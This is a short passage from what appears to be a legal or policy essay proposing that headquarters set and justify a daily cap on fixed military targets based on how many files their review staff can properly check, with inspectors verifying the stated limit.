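Law could also regulate the pace of strikes without timing each one. It could require a headquarters to state before a campaign how many fixed targets its staff can properly check in a day, and to postpone any beyond that number unless a commander records why a target cannot wait. With ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts and half an hour for each file, the limit would be 240 targets a day. Urgent targets would follow the shorter spoken procedure. Some headquarters would set the limit unrealistically high, so an inspector would need to compare it with the number of staff on duty.
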